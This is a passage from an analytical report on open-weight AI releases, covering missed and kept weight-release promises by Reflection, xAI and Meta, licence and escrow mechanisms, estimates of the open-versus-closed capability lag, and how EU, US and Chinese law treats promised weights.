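Z.ai also decided for itself how dangerous the model was, how long the repairs would take and when they were good enough. It announced the length of the delay before it had finished the evaluation, and did not say what results would make it wait longer. When OpenAI postponed gpt-oss for safety tests, it did not set a new date. A fixed date is convenient for customers and makes a broken promise easy to spot, but it puts pressure on a developer to release the weights regardless of what the tests find.

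A longer delay would also have disadvantaged defenders outside Z.ai's partner programme, who would have waited longer for a model they could run privately on their own code, while criminals with access to other capable models would not have had to wait. Attaching conditions to the date is probably a better remedy. Z.ai could have promised the weights for 28 August provided that an outside group had fine-tuned the final checkpoint as an attacker would, that the results stayed below a published limit, and that the makers of the most widely used software had received fixes for the worst flaws. Users would still have had a date to plan around and would have known in advance what could change it.

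## Promises that slipped, and how software licences make a date binding

Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai each published weights within two weeks of launching a hosted model, and each met the date it had given. Promises from Reflection AI, xAI and Meta remained unfulfilled for months. Reflection missed its first target by more than half a year. Meta did not publish one model it had announced and published another after nine weeks. xAI appears never to have published Grok 3, which its owner had promised for early 2026. None of the three faced any obvious consequence for being late. Some software companies make a promised date binding by writing it into the licence, but this works only because their users already have the code.

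### Reflection AI's moving target

Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, two former Google DeepMind researchers, founded Reflection AI in early 2024 and spent its first year on coding agents. In October 2025 the company raised $2 billion and presented itself as an American answer to Chinese open-weight developers such as DeepSeek. In *Building Frontier Open Intelligence*, the company said it was "building frontier open intelligence accessible to all" but gave no release date.

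The date came from press coverage of the funding. The American Bazaar reported that Reflection was aiming to release its first model "early next year", while eWeek's *Ex-DeepMind Staff Raise $2B to Challenge China's AI Edge* gave only "next year". David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI, publicly welcomed the plan before Reflection had a model.

By January 2026 the target date had moved. In an interview at Davos, Antonoglou said the company would release its model "later this year" (Heath, 2026, *Inside Reflection*). He hoped it would be "the most powerful open-weight model in the world".

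Reflection kept raising money despite the delay. In March 2026, as the original target period ended, investors put in about $2.5 billion more, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. They valued Reflection at $25 billion before the new money, about three times its October valuation. In May it signed an agreement with the US Department of Energy covering 17 national laboratories, and other agreements with the Pentagon. Its staff grew from about 60 to 230. Reflection had no foundation model of its own to offer in this period, and its earlier coding agent, Asimov, ran on other companies' models.

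The first target was probably unrealistic for a large model. Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) reported in June that Reflection had only just secured a major supply of chips, for which it would pay $150 million a month from July. Training then took about two months. Reflection might have had a smaller model in mind in October 2025, but it did not say so.

*A powerful new model from startup Reflection* (Olson, 2026) reported on 4 October 2026 that a release was close and that Reflection had been explaining its plans to people in Washington. Reflection unveiled the model, Beam, the next day. *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the weights would follow "later this month", after final red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Until then, only selected people from a waiting list could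 use an early version.

Reflection published the weights under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence on 16 October, after an 11-day wait, the same as for Kimi K3. *Reflection AI open-sources Beam's weights, post-training recipes* (Deutscher, 2026) lists what came with them: compressed copies, code for fine-tuning, settings for several popular programs that run models, and tools for checking how customisation affects the safeguards. A technical report followed in November.

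Whether Reflection kept its word therefore depends on which statement one picks. It missed "early next year" by more than six months, but met "later this year" with 11 weeks to spare and "later this month" with two weeks to spare. Beam did not fulfil the hope of leading the world. Kimi K3 ranks ahead of it in Reflection's own figures, and FutureSearch placed it 11th of the 12 open-weight models that Artificial Analysis listed. FutureSearch also cites a report that a larger model is due in early 2027, so Beam may not be the flagship investors expected.

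Outsiders had learned to doubt the company's dates. Before the launch, FutureSearch put the chance that the weights would be out by 15 October at only 10%, and its middle estimate was 25 January 2027. Beam came out on 16 October, so this time the doubters were too pessimistic.

### xAI and the six months for Grok 3

In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI published the weights of Grok 2.5, which had been its best model the year before. Musk wrote on X that "Grok 3 will be made open source in about 6 months", as quoted in The Daily Star's *Musk says xAI open sources Grok 2.5* (2025). That implied a release in late February 2026.

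Musk was already using "open source" loosely. Outlook Business' *Elon Musk's xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5* reports that xAI released the Grok 2.5 weights under a custom licence that limited commercial use of models built from them. xAI had released Grok 1 under the Apache 2.0 licence in March 2024, so readers of the August post could not know which kind of licence Grok 3 would have.

Two weeks before the six months were up, someone asked Musk on X whether Grok 3 would become openly available, and he answered "Yes". His answer only repeated the pledge from August, without the date, although TechBriefly (2026) wrote that it "fulfills a pledge".

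xAI did not release the weights by the end of February. Around July 2026, 0dev's *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open sourcing Grok 3* described users complaining about the missed date and said Grok 3 was still available mainly through proprietary services. 0dev is a small news site and a weak source for this. But xAI had trained Grok 3 on roughly 200,000 chips, so its release would have attracted wide coverage, and there is no known report of a release up to early December.

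"About" gives Musk a few weeks' grace, perhaps a month or two. It does not stretch to nine months.

xAI's gain from its promise is harder to identify than Reflection's. The promise made the release of an outdated model look like one step in a series, and it earned the company some credit for openness while Grok 3 was available only as a service. There is no evidence that the promise brought in investors or users.

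Lateness also does more damage to a promise of this type. xAI publishes an old model once its successor is established, when the old one has already lost much of its commercial value. Grok 3 came out in February 2025, so it would have been a year old on the promised date, and it was nearly two by December 2026. Even if xAI publishes the weights now, a start-up that planned a product around them in 2025 will have chosen another model long ago.

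### Meta's Behemoth and Muse Spark

Meta released two Llama 4 models in April 2025 and previewed a third, Llama 4 Behemoth, with nearly two trillion parameters. It reported that Behemoth beat leading closed models on several science and mathematics tests. Meta said the model was "still training" and gave no date for releasing its weights.

This was hardly a promise, but many readers took Behemoth's release for granted because Meta had published the weights of its earlier Llama models and presented Behemoth as the largest member of a family whose other members people could download that day. Twenty months later, Meta still had not released Behemoth and had moved on to a new line of models called Muse. In the meantime, Meta had been able to advertise scores that nobody outside the company could check. It had also used Behemoth to help train one of the smaller models, so the work was not wasted.

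Meta made a clearer commitment on 10 August 2026. It published a small model, Muse Glimmer, that runs on a personal computer, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that the weights of the much stronger Muse Spark 1.2 would follow. Press accounts of that commitment differ in how firm they make it sound:

- Chan (2026), in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*, wrote that Meta would provide "a way for developers to access" the model, which could describe an API.
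- Sunil (2026), in *Meta to release new AI model’s weights*, wrote that Meta would open the weights so that the public could download them.
- Asharq Al-Awsat's *Meta Launches New AI Model as Zuckerberg Champions Open-weight Push* (2026), summarising Reuters, had Meta planning more open-weight models "soon".
- The Chinese technology account 手机风向标 (2026), in *扎克伯格发6500字长文谈AI*, gave the most precise timing, which was within the coming weeks.

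Someone who read only one of these could have expected anything from a new API to a download by September.

In a 6,500-word essay published the same day, Zuckerberg asked for changes in US policy. He called for fewer restrictions on training data and defended distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs, arguing that American open models could not lead otherwise. The essay would have been less persuasive if Meta had offered only Glimmer, which has 30 billion parameters. By promising Muse Spark, Meta could present itself as a serious rival to the Chinese developers two months before it published a model that large.

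The weights came out on 15 October, 66 days after the promise. Meta named the download Muse Spark Open, and the title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that this is the promised model. It has 816 billion parameters, with 42 billion active for each token.

Meta kept this promise, but the release may have differed from what people expected in August. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), the model received additional safety training because its weights would be public, so it is not the same checkpoint as the hosted version. Its licence has "limited commercial terms", whereas Meta had called Glimmer's licence permissive. In August Sunil had described Muse Spark 1.2 as Meta's latest model, but Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta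 had since launched a more advanced one, Muse Wonder, which it intended to keep proprietary.

The October announcement contains a new promise of the same vague kind: a full evaluation report will be "available soon".

### Which promises can be broken

How much a promise to release weights commits its maker depends on whether there is a day on which it would count as broken. The Kimi K3 promise would have been broken on 28 July 2026 if the weights were still unpublished, but the Llama 4 Behemoth promise has no such date.

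| Statement | Kind | Last day that fits the words | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection, October 2025: aiming for "early next year" | Hope, with a rough date | About the end of March 2026 | Missed by more than six months |
| Reflection, January 2026: "later this year" | Dated, with a distant deadline | 31 December 2026 | Met on 16 October |
| Reflection, 5 October 2026: "later this month" | Dated | 31 October 2026 | Met on 16 October |
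| Musk, August 2025: Grok 3 "in about 6 months" | Dated, approximately | About the end of February 2026 | Missed, and apparently never delivered |
| Musk, February 2026: "Yes" | Vague | None | Apparently never delivered |
| Meta, April 2025: Behemoth is "still training" | Hope, and only implied | None | Never delivered |
| Meta, August 2026: Muse Spark 1.2 weights within weeks | Vague | None, though few people would accept six months | Delivered after 66 days |

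A missed date is most embarrassing when the developer said "will". Musk's post is the clearest case because he named the model, stated as fact that it would be open, and gave a period that anyone could count. Reflection can reply that it only aimed for early 2026, and that people often miss aims without having misled anyone.

A developer that promises weights "soon" can avoid criticism for as long as people are patient, but a company that needs the weights for a project cannot plan around that promise. A developer that does not yet know when it will finish can reasonably say "soon" at first and later name a specific week, as Alibaba did for Qwen3.8-Max.

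Conditional promises are the hardest to judge from outside. OpenAI named its conditions for releasing the full GPT-2, so if it had kept the model back, outsiders could have checked for new evidence of misuse. They could not check a promise to release a model "when it is safe" in the same way. Meta said that Muse Spark Open met the thresholds for release in its safety framework. If Meta had withheld the model, the public would have depended on the company to say which threshold the model had failed.

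A condition is still worth having, because a developer that finds a serious danger on the last day of testing ought to break its promise, but it matters whether the developer has to give a reason.

Embarrassment seems to be a weak penalty in any case. Investors roughly tripled Reflection's valuation while it was missing its first target. They may have seen a more realistic private schedule, and the money presumably helped the company finish the model. Still, the company could benefit from the public date without meeting it.

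### How a licence can carry a date

Software companies want customers to read, test and adapt their code, but they do not want a larger company to sell it as a rival service before they have earned back the cost of writing it. Two standard licences address this by restricting use of the code for a period, then converting to an open-source licence. MariaDB, a database company, introduced the Business Source License (BSL), and Sentry, which makes error-tracking software, published the Functional Source License (FSL) in 2023. Because of the restrictions, neither is an open-source licence until it converts.

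The process works like this:

1. The company publishes the source code of a version of its program, with the licence attached. Anyone can download it from that day.
2. During the delay, users have limited rights. The BSL lets them copy, change and share the code and use it for testing. For production use, meaning real work, they need whatever extra permission the company has written into the licence, or a separate agreement. The FSL is looser and allows any use except a product or service that competes with the company's own.
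3. The licence fixes when the delay ends. Under the BSL the company fills in a "Change Date" and names the open-source licence that will apply from then on. If it picks a date more than four years after the version first came out, the four-year limit applies instead. Companies commonly choose three or four years. The FSL always sets two years, followed by either the MIT or the Apache 2.0 licence.
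4. When the date arrives, everyone who has a copy gains the wider rights automatically. The company does not have to upload, sign or announce anything.

The FSL's two-year period runs separately for each version. Suppose a company publishes version 1.0 under the FSL on 1 March 2026 and version 1.1 on 1 September, and a customer downloads both. In 2027 a new owner buys the company, takes the code offline and declares that there will be no open release. The customer may still start selling a competing service built on version 1.0 on 1 March 2028, and may do the same with version 1.1 from 1 September. The new owner can put later versions under a different licence or stop publishing, but it cannot revoke the rights already granted for earlier ones.

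Nobody has to trust the company's intentions, because it granted the rights on the first day and postponed only when they take effect. In his post about Grok 3, Musk left the whole decision for later.

### Why the same clause would not deliver weights

A licence gives permission to do things with a copy. Under the BSL and the FSL, the customer already has a copy and lacks only some of the permissions. A user of a hosted model has an account and a record of past answers, but no copy of the weights. If xAI's terms of service had placed Grok 3 under the Apache licence from 24 February 2026, its customers would have gained full rights to files on xAI's servers that they had no way to obtain.

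| | Source code under the BSL or FSL | Promised weights |
|---|---|---|
| What users hold at the start | A full copy of the code | An account with the developer |
| What changes on the date | The rules for using that copy | Nothing, until the developer uploads the files |
| What happens if the company changes its mind | Users keep the future rights to versions they have | Users get nothing |
| What happens if the company closes | The same | The weights may be lost or sold |

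Software companies also risk less than AI developers when the date arrives. By then, outsiders have been reading the code for two years or more, and the extra rights mostly affect who may compete with whom. But when a developer uploads weights, the public gains everything at once, including the ability to remove the safeguards.

But the clause would work for weights that are already public under a restrictive licence. Moonshot could have set an end date for the hosting condition in the Kimi K3 licence, after which large cloud companies could sell access to the model without an agreement. Meta could do the same with the commercial terms of Muse Spark Open. Everyone who had downloaded the files would then gain the rights automatically, as with software. The period would have to be much shorter than two years to be much use, since Moonshot launched a better model three months after K3. Six or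 twelve months would protect the developer's income when the model is most valuable and lift the restrictions while the model is still worth using.

### Ways to bind a developer before the upload

Weights that are still private need an arrangement that forces someone to hand over the files. In software, companies sometimes use escrow, in which a supplier deposits its source code with a neutral third party that passes it to the customer if, for instance, the supplier goes bankrupt. For an AI model, the developer could deposit the checkpoint with an escrow agent on the launch date and publish the file's cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from the contents that changes if anybody alters the file. On the agreed date, the agent would upload the weights, and anyone could recalculate the hash to confirm that they match the deposit.

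Escrow has serious drawbacks for model weights. It creates another copy that thieves could target. The agent would also need authority to hold the weights back if late tests revealed a danger, so somebody would have to decide in advance what counts as a danger. And an agent can hold only a model that exists, so escrow could have covered Grok 3, which xAI had finished months before it made the promise, but not the model Reflection was describing in October 2025.

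Publishing the hash without the deposit is easier and carries almost no risk. It would show whether the published weights were the ones the developer had at launch, provided that the developer hashed the checkpoint it was serving, but it would not make the developer release anything. With Qwen3.8-Max and Muse Spark, where the published weights differ from the launch weights by design, each developer would have had to explain the difference on the first day.

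Customers with enough bargaining power could write a release date into their contracts. A bank that pays for hosted access because it expects to run the model itself by March could insist on a refund, or a private copy of the weights, if the upload is late. AI companies already accept precise terms when they rent computers. Reflection's lease with SpaceX has a start date, a monthly price and a right for either side to end it with 90 days' notice. FutureSearch describes Reflection's government and corporate deals as "all memoranda, none priced", which suggests that few of them would let a partner demand a model by a set date. Investors could hold back part of their money until the weights are public. But a private contract helps only the people who sign it, unless it requires the developer to publish the weights for everyone.

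Consumer and securities law offer limited help when a promised release slips. Both can punish a company for statements that mislead buyers or investors, but a wrong prediction is generally not enough. A claimant would normally have to show that the company did not believe its own date or had no good basis for it, and that the claimant relied on the date and lost money. People waiting for Grok 3 expected a free download, so most would struggle to show a loss. Reflection's investors made large profits on paper. Meta's shareholders would have to argue that the fate of Behemoth mattered to the value of a company that earns its money from advertising. A customer would have a stronger claim if they bought a year's subscription because the developer had advertised that the weights were coming, when its staff already knew that they were not. None of the three developers is known to have faced such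 a claim over a late or missing model.

A developer could promise to decide by a set date whether to release the weights, instead of promising to release them. On that date it would either upload the weights or publish its reason for withholding them and a new date, along with the test results if the reason was safety. The developer could still stop a dangerous release. Such a promise would also have obliged xAI to explain itself at the end of February 2026.

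## How far open-weight models trail, and which date is counted

In estimates published in 2026, the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by two to ten months. Most of that spread comes from the choice of test. Counting a model from its launch date instead of the date its weights were released usually shortens its lag by only a week or two. The effect is larger when the estimate is made before the promised weights are released.

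### How the subtraction works

Lag on a test is the number of days between a closed model first reaching a given score and an open-weight model matching it. OpenAI released o1-preview, a closed model, on 12 September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its open-weight R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 matched o1-preview's scores on several tests, so on those it was 130 days behind. The example comes from *how far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong that analyzes 17 tests.

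yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, writes the calculation as gap = *D* − *T*. *D* is the day the open model came out, and *T* is the earliest day any closed model had scored at least as high. For a model with promised weights, *D* could be the launch date or the weights date. *T* is just as uncertain, because a laboratory may have had its closed model for months before selling it.

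How far open-weight models trail also depends on the date of measurement. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, 2026) compared models on 3 December 2026, using an Artificial Analysis index that scores models from different years on a common scale. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, because Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score on 1 September. On 3 December Kimi was still the best open-weight model, and its lag had grown by 29 days to 93. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind at its release on 1 December and 177 days behind two days later.

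The lag grows by a day every day and drops when a better open-weight model arrives. People tend to estimate it just after a major open-weight release, when it is low. In February, Lambert (2026) observed in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that every four to six months a new model prompts discussion of how close open models have come.

### What the main estimates count

Epoch AI avoids the timing problem by averaging the lag over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model then available and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. It compared the models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. It recalculated the index repeatedly from random samples of the test scores, and counted the closed model as not significantly better if the open one beat it in at least 5% of the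 recalculations.

This gave an average lag of four months. The rule is lenient because a model that probably trails can still pass. Requiring the open model's main estimate to be higher raised the lag to six months. Epoch AI's previous estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

Hugging Face published its autumn survey, *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Reynolds, 2026), on 30 November. The survey's figure of two to five months for the lag behind closed models comes from a composite leaderboard called AI World, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026).

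When Kimi K3 launched, Nathan Lambert judged, without using a formula, that the gap had shrunk from a "debated 6-9 months" to "say 3-5 months". The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at hacking skills. In July, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

| Source | Estimate | Date counted for open-weight models |
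|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | 93 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro), 177 days (Ergo) | Weights date |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Four months on average, six on the stricter rule | Release date of each version, with no separate field for the weights date |
| Reynolds, November 2026 | Two to five months | Not stated in 凤凰网's account |
| Lambert, July 2026 | Three to five months | Launch date, assuming that K3's weights would follow |
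| AISI, July 2026 | Four to seven months, hacking only | Release date, but AISI waited for K3's weights before testing it |

The investor Tunguz also used the launch date, writing that Moonshot "shipped" K3 as an open-weight model on 16 July. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) handles this better by labelling each of the ten highest-scoring models in its chart as open weights, closed, or "Weights promised, not shipped".

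### Recomputing the lag with both dates

Raschka puts Kimi K3 95 days behind the closed model it matched, counting to the release of K3's weights on 27 July. The closed model must therefore have come out on 23 April, the day OpenAI released GPT-5.5. The lag is 84 days if counted to K3's hosted launch on 16 July.

The figure for Qwen3.8-Max is rougher. The model scored below K3 on Artificial Analysis' main index, so a closed model had probably reached its level by 23 April at the latest. This gives a minimum lag of 102 days if counted to the launch on 3 August, or 111 days if counted to the publication of the weights on 12 August.

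| Model | Lag from launch date | Lag from weights date | Difference | Share of the longer lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 84 days | 95 days | 11 days | 12% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | At least 102 days | At least 111 days | 9 days | At most 8% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 52 days | 64 days | 12 days | 19% |

Dating Qwen3.8-Max from its preview on 19 July shortens its lag by 24 days, or about a fifth. The choice of date matters more when lags are shorter, as K3.1 Pro's row shows. Moonshot made users wait only one day longer for K3.1 Pro than for K3, but the wait was a much larger share of the lag.

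These differences are small for a finished release. Between a model's announcement and the release of its weights, they can be much bigger, because which model counts as the best open one depends on the date used. On 20 July 2026, the strongest open-weight model people could download was probably Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which yaroslavvb matches with GPT-5.4, released on 5 March. Open models were therefore 137 days behind. Counting K3 as already open would have given 88 days, 49 fewer, but the two matches come from different Artificial Analysis indexes, so the exact difference is uncertain.

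Lambert made his estimate of three to five months in that same week. The lower figure, 88 days, is just under three months, and 137 days is about four and a half. The gap would therefore have fallen within his range even if Moonshot had not published the weights, though towards the upper end.

An average like Epoch AI's is less sensitive to which date is counted. If its researchers had counted K3 as open eleven days early, the lag would have been about 49 days too short on each of those days, but the average over a 148-day period would have changed by less than four days.

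### When did the closed laboratory have it?

The same choice of date can matter far more for closed models. Epoch AI's table has two dates for OpenAI's o3: 20 December 2024, when the company announced it, and 16 April 2025, when customers could use it. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, which scores slightly higher than o3 in the same table, came out on 27 January 2026. That was 286 days after o3's public release and 403 days after its announcement, so counting from the announcement makes the lag 41% longer.

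OpenAI must have had some version of o3 before it announced it, so even 403 days probably understates the gap. But the company may have kept training the model between December and April, in which case the December version had not yet reached the score that K2.5 later matched. Outsiders face the same uncertainty when a developer launches one checkpoint and publishes the weights of another.

Laboratories rarely say when they first had a model. If OpenAI had GPT-5.5 for 30 days before releasing it, K3's lag was 125 days. If OpenAI had it for as long as the time between o3's announcement and release, the lag was 212 days, more than twice Raschka's figure. Raschka warns that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

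The right pair of dates depends on the question. For a customer choosing between two services, launch dates are enough, and 84 days is a fair figure for how far Moonshot's product trailed OpenAI's. Comparing the companies' research would require both internal dates, since Moonshot also had K3 before launch. The weights date is needed to measure how long a capability stayed under its developers' control. Lambert wrote that either the "open-to-closed or American-to-Chinese" gap had shrunk. K3's launch was immediate evidence about the American lead over China, but it became evidence about open weights only once people could download them.

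### One model, several lags

GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026 with its weights available, and several groups tested it. They got very different lags for the same release:

| Test | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis' main index, from yaroslavvb | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 3.4 months |
| CAISI, hacking | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, 70 short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
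| CAISI, overall capability | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Just under 7 months |

CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in hacking than overall. AISI's two results differ because the tests require different skills. The short tasks cover single steps, such as finding a flaw in a program, while the main simulated network requires a chain of 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only partway through the chain. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

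The gap between the first and last rows is more than three months, about ten times the effect of K3's waiting period.

Public tests tend to favour open models. The LessWrong analysis found a lag of four to six months on tests whose questions anyone can read, and eight to ten months on private ones. It suggests that developers of open models may train towards the public tests or fail to remove the questions from their training data. Epoch AI gives similar reasons for thinking that its own estimate of a four-month lag may be too low.

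Part of that difference could come from how private tests are run. To keep their questions secret, testers often use an outside host instead of the developer's own service, and a badly configured host can lower a model's scores and make the lag look longer than it is. Most outside hosts of Kimi K3 came close to Moonshot's own results, but that comparison covered only one model.

Many scores also come from the developers, who can choose favourable settings. For the LessWrong analysis, Claude Opus 4.7 checked where the scores for each of the 17 tests came from. Only six tests had a single independent tester who ran all the models in comparable conditions. Mozilla says most of the scores in its comparison of K3 with closed models come from vendors. Developers of closed models choose their settings too, so it is hard to know whether this makes the gap look larger or smaller than it is.

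If a model's downloadable weights are weaker than its hosted version, using the hosted version's score understates how far open-weight models trail. This may apply to Qwen3.8-Max, whose published checkpoint scored lower on office work. That checkpoint handles only text, so it has not matched any model on image tests, and its lag there cannot be measured.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark suits models from a particular period, so it is a mistake to use one set of benchmarks for all past models. Recent models all get nearly full marks on an old test, while early models all score close to zero on a new one.

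*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) shows that a single index can mislead. On Artificial Analysis' main index, open-weight models' lag had been shrinking since mid-2024, and a straight line through the points reached zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin repeated the calculation for 18 individual tests and found that their average lag had stayed just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on a related index.

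Lag can also be measured only for scores that open models have already matched. In the Hugging Face survey, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved 69% of the tasks in a software engineering test, one point less than Claude Fable 5. But on a test of scientific work, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 13%, while most other open models scored below 10%. No open model has reached 63%, so the lag at that score is still unknown. The figure of two to five months covers only earlier gaps, and the next one may last longer.

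### The lag as time to prepare

Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) starts from the point that someone who wants to use AI for an attack needs only a model good enough for that attack, not the best one available. Although the best model keeps getting more expensive to build, any fixed level of ability quickly becomes cheaper to reproduce. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a good gaming chip a couple of years later.

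Toner compares this with an imaginary world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. At first, governments could watch a few mines and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because soil contains a little uranium. She concludes that trying to keep a dangerous AI capability from ever spreading would become more invasive and less effective.

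Her alternative is to treat the time between frontier models and widely available ones as an adaptation buffer, when people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already called for more work on adaptation as a complement to changing what AI systems can do.

For cybersecurity, Toner suggests training the operators of power grids and other critical infrastructure, building the best models into defensive software before attackers have them, and planning how to recover from a major attack. For biological threats, her suggestions include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and detecting outbreaks faster. She offers these as rough ideas because she is not an expert in either field.

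In Toner's account, the buffer differs from the lag because it begins when people can clearly forecast a capability, which may be before any closed model with that capability goes on sale. In 2025 she thought the buffer for AI that helps novices make known pathogens had already begun, because OpenAI had reported that its models were on the cusp of giving such help. Delaying wide availability or forecasting the capability earlier would therefore lengthen the buffer.

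The buffer's end is also debatable. The natural choice is the date the weights are published, because the developer loses control of the model that day. But if a hosted service does little to stop misuse, attackers can start on the launch date. The Firefox attacks with GLM-5.3, for example, needed only paid APIs. For an attacker who will use only a home computer, the buffer ends later. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that frontier performance reaches consumer hardware within a year.

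### Is a few months enough?

Lambert calls the lag "our natural buffer", but thinks that three, six or even nine months is very short. The customary 90 days for fixing a single software flaw would take up nearly all of K3's 95-day lag. If the lag were counted from K3's launch, it would end six days before that deadline. Replacing old equipment in hospitals or water plants takes far longer than the lag by either count.

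Toner accepts much of this. She writes that if AI advances very quickly and several threats arrive at once, she does not like society's chances. A new technique could also make models already downloaded much better at hacking, leaving no buffer at all. She still thinks that making the most of the buffer is a better aim than restricting access indefinitely. Some of the measures she suggests, such as better disease monitoring, would also help in emergencies that don't involve AI.

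A buffer can also go unused. Lambert worries that heavy regulation of open-weight models would make this worse by persuading much of the world that it no longer needed to act. He also thinks the dangers so far have been exaggerated, and that releasing the weights of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in July 2026 would have done relatively little harm. If he is right, society had more time with that generation of models than the lag suggests. He does not expect this to remain true of stronger models.

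The short lag is a good reason to start preparing from forecasts and early test results. A hospital that waits for an open-weight model before reviewing its security has lost all of that time. If it starts when a closed model goes on sale, it might have three to seven months, on most of the estimates above. Anyone who acted on the announcement of o3 had another 117 days, far more than the two weeks Z.ai gained by holding back GLM-5.3's weights.

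## How laws treat weights that are promised but not published

A promise to publish weights has almost no legal effect in the European Union, the United States or China. Launching the model as a hosted service and uploading its weights do have legal effects, which vary by jurisdiction.

| Rules | Effect of the hosted launch | Effect of uploading the weights |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The developer's duties apply | Some duties end, but only if the licence is open enough and the model poses no "systemic risk" |
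| California's SB 53 | A developer of a very large model must publish a transparency report | Probably none, if the weights are the same as the hosted model's |
| China's draft export controls | None, if foreigners use the model through an API, website or app | The developer of a listed model needs an automatic licence first, and the controls no longer cover the model once it is public |

### The European exemption for open models

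The EU's AI Act has rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies build into their products. The company that develops such a model and offers it in the EU is its provider. A provider must:

- keep technical documentation for regulators
- give documentation to companies that build on the model
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the training data

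A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there before it offers the model.

Open models are exempt from the first two duties and from the need for a representative, but the copyright policy and the training summary remain compulsory. The law firm Slaughter and May quotes the conditions for exemption in *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you*. The licence must be free and open-source and let people access, use, modify and distribute the model. The developer must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and how to use it.

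In guidelines issued in July 2025, the European Commission added the condition that the provider may not monetise the model directly or indirectly, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Dual licensing, in which some users get a free licence and others have to buy one, counts as monetisation. So does demanding users' data in exchange for access.

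A model available only through an API cannot meet these conditions, even if its developer has announced a date for releasing the weights. The exemption covers models whose weights "are made publicly available", and that wording does not include weights that will be public later. The duties apply until the weights are released, because the Act's preamble lists APIs among the ways of placing a model on the market.

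Suppose a Korean start-up trains a model with 8 billion parameters. It opens an API to European customers on 1 March and publishes the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence on 15 March. It needs a representative in the EU and both sets of documentation for those two weeks, but not from 15 March onwards. It could have avoided the extra work by releasing the API and the weights on the same day, or by keeping European customers off the API until it published the weights.

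Publishing weights can also bring a developer under the Act even if it has no European customers. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* describes a developer that supplies a model to a company outside the EU, which then sells a product built on the model in Europe. The developer generally counts as the model's provider unless it has clearly excluded such use. A developer can see which companies are building on a model it offers only as a hosted service, but it may not know once it has published the weights.

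### Would the K3 and Qwen licences qualify?

Neither licence would qualify, even if the weights were published. Moonshot requires large companies to sign a separate agreement before they sell access to Kimi K3, and Alibaba has a similar condition for Qwen3.8-Max. The Commission's guidelines disqualify a model if its terms require a separate commercial licence for particular uses or include restrictions that start at a certain number of users. If Moonshot and Alibaba charge for those agreements, their models would probably fail the monetisation test too.

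The condition that very large products display the model's name is less of a problem, because the guidelines let a licence require credit to the developer. Kimi K2's licence had only this condition, so it was much more likely to qualify than K3's. A customer who relied on K2's terms while waiting for K3 could therefore have misjudged K3's status in Europe.

Alibaba's smaller Qwen3.8-27B has the standard Apache 2.0 licence, so it would pass the licence test. Alibaba can also keep selling hosted access to a model like this, as long as people can still use the published weights without paying.

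### Working out the compute threshold

The licence matters less for the largest models, because the exemption excludes any model with systemic risk, which the Act defines as a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10^25 calculations. A provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can classify a model trained with fewer calculations as having systemic risk because of its abilities or reach.

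Researchers estimate training compute with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

For each token, the computer does about two calculations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction. It does about four more per parameter to work out how to adjust the weights. In a mixture-of-experts model such as K3, only the active parameters count.

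K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so each token takes about 624 billion calculations. At that rate, it reaches 10^25 calculations after about 16 trillion tokens. The table also gives results for two other models and for the 10^26 threshold in American and Chinese rules.

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens needed to reach 10^25 | Tokens needed to reach 10^26 |
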